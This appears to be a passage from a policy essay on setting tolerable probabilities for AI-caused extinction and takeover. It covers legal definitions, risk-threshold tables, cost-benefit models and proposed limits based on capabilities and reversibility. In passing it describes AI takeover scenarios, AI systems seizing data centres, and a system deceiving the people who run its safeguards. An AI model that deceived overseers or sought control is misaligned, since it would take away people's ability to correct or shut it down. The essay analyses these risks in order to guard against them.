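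The $1 billion alternative would cover some takeovers that kill nobody. AI systems that seized data centres or emptied bank accounts would soon cause losses above that amount, and the FRONTIER Act covers intangible property as well as physical goods. The alternative would not cover a takeover in which people signed everything over voluntarily. The state laws and the federal bill also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, presumably to protect ordinary military and police work, but a government that used AI to entrench itself permanently could qualify for this exemption by first making each step legal.

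Legislators could close part of this gap by counting a lasting loss of human control as a catastrophic risk, with no minimum number of casualties or amount of financial damage. They might add this to the containment language that Subramanyam wanted. They would need to define loss of control about as narrowly as Sienicki and Sienicki do, so that companies would not have to report depending on a chatbot as a catastrophe.

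## Setting a tolerable probability for AI-caused extinction

None of the laws described so far sets a probability at which a catastrophic risk from AI becomes too high. Suppose a regulator accepts one expected death a year from each hazard. The highest acceptable annual probability of an event is then one divided by the number of people it would kill.

| Outcome | Lives the regulator counts | Highest yearly probability |
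|---|---|---|
| Industrial accident | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe epidemic | 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Disaster that kills 99 percent, with full recovery | 8.217 billion | 1 in 8.2 billion |
| Extinction, counting only present people | 8.3 billion | 1 in 8.3 billion (about 1.2 in 10 billion) |
| Extinction, counting Bostrom's 10^16 future lives as well | 10^16 | 1 in 10^16 |

Counting future people makes the limit for extinction about 1.2 million times stricter and leaves the others unchanged. But no assessment could verify that the stricter limit is met. An event with a yearly probability of 1 in 10^16 would happen, on average, once in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. Even the limit based on present lives allows one extinction, on average, in nearly twice the age of the Earth.

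Governments tolerate much more than one expected death a year from useful technologies. Shulman and Thornley cite an average of about 41,000 road deaths a year in the United States. If the world accepted that many expected deaths a year from AI, and counted only people alive today, the limit on the probability of extinction would be about 1 in 200,000 a year. The benefits of AI could therefore justify a much looser limit than the one in the table, if they outweighed that many expected deaths.

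### The cost of an open-ended top band

A regulator might prefer a few broad bands of severity to a separate probability limit for every death toll. Suppose the top band covers any event that kills more than 1 million people, and the limit on its probability is 1 in 10,000 a year. That limit allows about 100 expected deaths a year if the event kills just over 1 million people, but 830,000 if it kills everyone, not counting future generations.

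A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to a 1 percent chance of extinction over a century. That yearly risk is also 87 times the upper bound on natural extinction risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated from the survival of early humans. If the limit applied to each company separately, ten companies at the limit could together create a risk of nearly 10 percent per century.

An open-ended band also lets a developer raise the probability of extinction, as long as it lowers the probability of a smaller disaster by the same amount. Suppose a model has a 9 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing a pandemic with 2 million deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction. Its developer could improve the safeguards against pandemics, then release a more capable version with those two probabilities reversed. The total would still be 1 in 10,000, but expected deaths would rise from about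 83,000 a year to about 747,000.

Splitting the band solves this problem. Holding expected deaths at 100 a year would limit the annual probability to 1 in 100,000 for an event that kills 10 million people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills a billion, and 1 in 83 million for one that kills everyone. A permanent takeover without deaths would still need its own limit.

### Limits in other industries

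Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, looked at how regulators in older industries set risk limits. Some limits apply to one person's risk of death, some to the risk of an accident that kills many people, and some to the risk of a technical failure.

| Field | Risk | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
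| US aviation | Failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| US rocket launches | Debris, toxic release and blast combined | 1 in 10,000 |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in 1 million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

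The nuclear limits show why a rule about individual risk is not enough for extinction. If everyone on Earth faced an independent 1 in a million risk of death each year, about 8,300 people would die in a typical year. If everyone could only die together, almost every year would pass without a death, but each year would carry a 1 in a million chance of extinction. Each person's risk is the same in both cases. Regulators therefore often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

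Those limits are much stricter than the illustration with one expected death a year. UK regulators accept a probability for a transport accident with 1,000 deaths that amounts to one expected death in a thousand years. At the same number of expected deaths, the limit for extinction would be 1 in 8.3 trillion a year. Extending the Swiss limit for unacceptable risk to extinction gives about 1 in 8 × 10^15, which is close to the result of counting 10^16 future lives, even though the Swiss limit gives no weight to future generations.

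This extension applies the limits far beyond their original purpose. A Swiss tunnel is one of many, and its benefits are modest compared with those people expect from AI. Koessler and colleagues also reproduce a standard graph of tolerable accident frequencies, whose scale ends at 10,000 deaths. Existing practice gives a regulator good reason to be strict about large accidents, but it doesn't establish a tolerable probability of extinction.

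Koessler and colleagues report that regulators usually set a tolerable probability by copying another industry's or looking at the risks that people already accept. Few do a full cost-benefit analysis, which may be necessary for AI because its possible benefits have no close equivalent. As a shortcut, maritime regulators estimated how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, using airlines' revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. This method would suit AI poorly because revenue may miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

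### What companies have done since 2024

Koessler and colleagues advised AI companies to state how much risk they would accept, but not to decide whether to release a model based on that number alone. They recommended that companies use it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without further safeguards, and then test models mainly for those capabilities. Sixteen companies had recently promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define using estimates of risk, model capabilities or other measures.

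Most AI companies set capability thresholds without stating the risk tolerance that should have helped determine them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' policies in 2025, and all scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Several also judged their risks relative to those of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company appearing to lower its own.

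Later research hasn't settled how to fill the gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists setting criteria and deciding which risks to accept among the stages with unresolved problems. The European Union's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus on what that is. Companies can reasonably say that their estimates are too uncertain for a strict numerical rule, but they could still state what level of risk they are aiming for, because choosing a tolerance doesn't require a forecast.

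### Estimates of the risk

Public estimates of the danger are far above any of these limits. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, gives a much lower figure from the forecasting site Metaculus. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the Australian government minister and economist Andrew Leigh published by the Australian Treasury, describes a large survey of AI researchers. These and other estimates differ both in their numbers and in what they count as a disaster.

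| Who made the estimate | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% within a decade | Extinction |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | Extinction caused by AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Metaculus forecasters, March 2026 | About 3% by 2100 | AI's share of the risk of extinction or near-extinction |
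| 2,778 AI researchers | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | About 10% in a century | Existential catastrophe caused by AI |

Grey and Segerie point out that people use "doom" for extinction, existential catastrophe and permanent disempowerment alike. Writers also sometimes change the label when they cite someone else's estimate. Leigh and *The Economics of p(doom)* both present Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, for all causes together, as a probability of extinction, but Ord was estimating the chance of existential catastrophe, which is a wider category.

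Treating AI takeover as equivalent to extinction can distort a calculation of expected deaths. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10 percent. If takeover always meant extinction, the expected toll would be 830 million deaths. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill half of all people in expectation and cause extinction a quarter of the time. Under those guesses, the expected toll is 415 million and the chance of extinction is 2.5 percent. A regulator who wants to limit extinction and disempowerment separately needs a forecast for each.

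A 10 percent risk over a decade is about 1 percent a year if spread evenly. That is 87 million times the illustrative limit based on present lives, and about 100 times the very lax limit for the open-ended band. The Metaculus figure is roughly 1 in 2,400 a year, still four times the lax limit. Anyone who believes either estimate and accepts any of these limits can conclude that the risk is too high without deciding how much future people matter.

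These estimates are judgements about something that has never happened, and Axios notes that a researcher who says 10 percent may mainly be expressing great uncertainty. Few people would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing. But passengers can usually stay home without losing much, while the case for taking a risk with AI depends on what people would lose without it.

### A separate rule for existential outcomes

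One response is to treat existential outcomes as intolerable, so that ordinary benefits cannot justify any probability of them. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which prohibit a danger outright instead of managing it. A rule for AI could also use a numerical limit, as long as it was far stricter than the limit for recoverable disasters.

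*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a near-ban that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers had found proper ways to reduce the risk. The proposal builds on a public statement by tens of thousands of people calling for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and strong public support for it. This test avoids false precision because it requires no probability, though governments would still have to decide how many scientists make a consensus.

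Leigh's lecture gives an economic reason for a separate category. Economists often measure welfare as

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt,

where E means the expected value, u(c_t) is the well-being that people get from consumption at time t, and ρ is the discount rate. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A war or recession lowers consumption for a time, but extinction switches S_t to 0 for good. Leigh also argues that uncertainty about the probability is a reason for more caution, because nobody could learn from the mistake.

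This equation shows why extinction differs from a recoverable disaster, but S_t doesn't capture a permanent dictatorship, because humanity would survive under it. The dictatorship would appear only as lower well-being in every later year. If a legislature wrote a special rule for extinction alone, the rule would also leave out permanent dictatorship.

The omission would matter even for a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that enforcement could create some routes to authoritarian rule, although it considers the danger smaller than on the present course. A government that compared only the risks of extinction would ignore the possibility that the institutions enforcing the ban take permanent control.

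### Precautions that present lives can justify

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do far more to prevent catastrophe even if future generations count for nothing. They estimate the risk of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people by combining Ord's figures of 10 percent for AI and 3 percent for engineered pandemics with 5 percent for nuclear war, and get at least 17 percent over a century. If the risk is constant, it is about 1.85 percent per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is then about 1 percent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

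The calculation treats every existential catastrophe caused by AI as killing at least 5 billion people, which is not part of Ord's definition. The error may be small on average, because 5 billion is five-ninths of Shulman and Thornley's upper limit of 9 billion for the population, and that fraction is close to Greenblatt's guess of half.

The $400 billion programme Shulman and Thornley consider already passed their test with very cautious assumptions. They think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic than 0.1. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. About 80 percent of the American life-years the programme would save belong to people already alive.

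*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) makes a similar argument about AI alone. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per head. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output to limit a risk of death from Covid-19 of about 0.3 percent.

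How much to spend also depends on whether spending works. If s is the share of national output spent on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and Jones first sets it cautiously at 0.01. The risk is 1 percent, and the value of a remaining life is 180 times a person's yearly consumption. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8 percent. In the full model, effectiveness depends on how much the country has already spent. Jones's baseline assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. It is then best to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

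Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output, and nearly two-thirds of the runs supported spending at least 1 percent. But in a third of them the best amount was nothing, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. The case for large precautions therefore depends on whether spending can effectively reduce the risk, even though it doesn't depend on future generations.

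Counting future generations can still change the amount to spend. When Jones adds one generation the size of the present population, the best share to spend in the baseline rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. With Sagan's 500 trillion future lives in the same model, it rises to about 97 percent. That would leave people almost nothing to live on and would only lower the risk from 0.67 to 0.50 percent. This is an extreme example of why Shulman and Thornley think a government can't base its policy on the full value of the future.

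The difference can also determine whether any spending is justified. If the risk is only 0.1 percent and Jones's other baseline assumptions hold, counting only present lives justifies no spending, but adding the one future generation justifies spending about 5 percent of output.

### Bostrom's argument for accepting some risk

People now alive might have a lot to gain from superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares it to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive will die without a cure for ageing. The simplest version of the argument assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy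 when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If success added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

The calculation also treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and he tests a version in which each extra year is worth less than the one before. With the degree of risk aversion he uses, a person would refuse the coin flip but still accept about a 93 percent risk of death for a chance at 1,400 years. A person who thought 1,400 years only twice as good as 40 would accept a risk of no more than 50 percent.

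The simple model compares launching immediately with never launching, so neither figure is a recommended level of risk. In Bostrom's models where waiting can make AI safer, the best delay is usually at most a few years, or longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. In many of these models, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and pause before using it fully, since researchers learn fastest when they can study the real system. The best delay is also longer if people care less about years in the distant future and life after the launch would be no better than now.

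The main limitation of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is its person-affecting assumption. In a forum discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied to critics that this may be one part of a more plausible view, and that he would not defend it as the correct view overall. According to an introductory note to a version posted online, the analysis for all possible future people was left for later work that might never get done. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

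We can see how much the assumption matters by adding F to the simple model. Count each person's remaining 40 years as one life, so that success gives every living person the equivalent of 35 lives. The launch is then worthwhile when

(1 − x) × (35N + F) > N + F.

If F, the number of future lives, is 500 trillion, the limit on the acceptable extinction risk x falls from 97 percent to about 1 in 1,800. With 10^16 future lives, it is about 1 in 35,000. These limits assume that humanity would have the same long future without superintelligence. If humanity instead had a 5 percent chance of losing that future to something else, and a successful launch removed that danger, the acceptable risk would rise to about 5 percent. Someone who cares greatly about future generations could therefore favour a dangerous launch only if not launching were also dangerous.

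### Limits that do not need tiny probabilities

A common objection to strict numerical limits is that nobody can measure the probabilities. This is true of a limit of 1 in 8.3 billion. Testers would need about 25 billion independent trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the probability of failure is below that limit. In one of Bostrom's models, safety tests can identify an obviously terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk of catastrophe from a 20 percent risk.

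Engineers compensate for the shortage of trials by breaking an accident into steps. A US study of nuclear reactors did this on a large scale in 1975, assigning a probability to each failure that could contribute to a disaster. Suppose an AI system has four safeguards and each fails once in a thousand cases. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in a trillion cases. But if there is a 1 in a million chance that the system can deceive the people who run all four, the risk is at least 1 in a million.

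Jackson and colleagues explain that the nuclear method works when engineers can identify and limit the ways a machine might fail, which they can't yet do for general-purpose AI. Koessler and colleagues add that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that companies know more about their models while governments know more about potential attackers. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. If approval depends on whether a risk is 1 in 8 billion or 1 in 9 billion, a company's estimate will probably reflect the result it wants.

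The objection is much weaker against limits on what people can observe. A regulator can start with a rough tolerance, trace the ways a model could cause harm, and find the capabilities at which the risk would become too high. For a biological attack, separate experts could judge how much a model helps with having the idea, obtaining the organism, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. The regulator could then set limits on the most important steps. It might need to know whether the risk was closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, but it wouldn't need an estimate to ten decimal places.

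Reversibility can serve as a similar limit. Before a company lets AI systems control a power grid or train their own successors, it could be required to show that staff can stop them, restore an earlier version and run the service without them. Whether an occasional failure is tolerable may depend on whether people can correct it and shut the system down. This limit also covers an AI takeover in which nobody is killed.

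These limits still involve a tolerance for risk, because someone must decide how much help with a pathogen is too much. A capability limit that ignores how many people would misuse that help may be needlessly strict. Safeguards against loss of control are also less developed than the limits would require. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies mostly described research they hoped to do. If no safeguard is good enough, the limit should stop the company from going ahead, even if the danger is hard to quantify.

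### When the distinction changes a decision

Many precautions, such as securing a dangerous model against theft, are worth taking whether a disaster would kill a million people or everyone. Shulman and Thornley's programme includes better protective equipment, vaccines for the most threatening families of viruses, and research on controlling AI. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. They calculate that lowering the annual risk of another pandemic that costly by 0.2 percentage points would by itself justify spending $32 billion a year, so a health ministry could approve the spending without considering extinction.

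The distinction matters more when many people alive today would die because of a precaution. According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose, very optimistically, that a successful superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths. If only present lives count, delaying it by a year is worthwhile when the delay lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points. If 500 trillion future lives count too, a reduction of 1 in 8 million is enough. A year of safety work that cut the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent would justify the delay either way, but a cut from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would justify it only if the future lives count.
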